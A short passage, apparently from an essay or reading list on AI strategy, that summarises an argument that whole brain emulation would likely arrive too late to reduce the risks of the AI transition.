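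A first stage could still matter if it came early enough for enhanced people to influence how others build AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines whether emulations could reduce the risks of that transition. Human emulation is a few decades away and AI is already speeding up AI research, so emulations would probably arrive too late to help.
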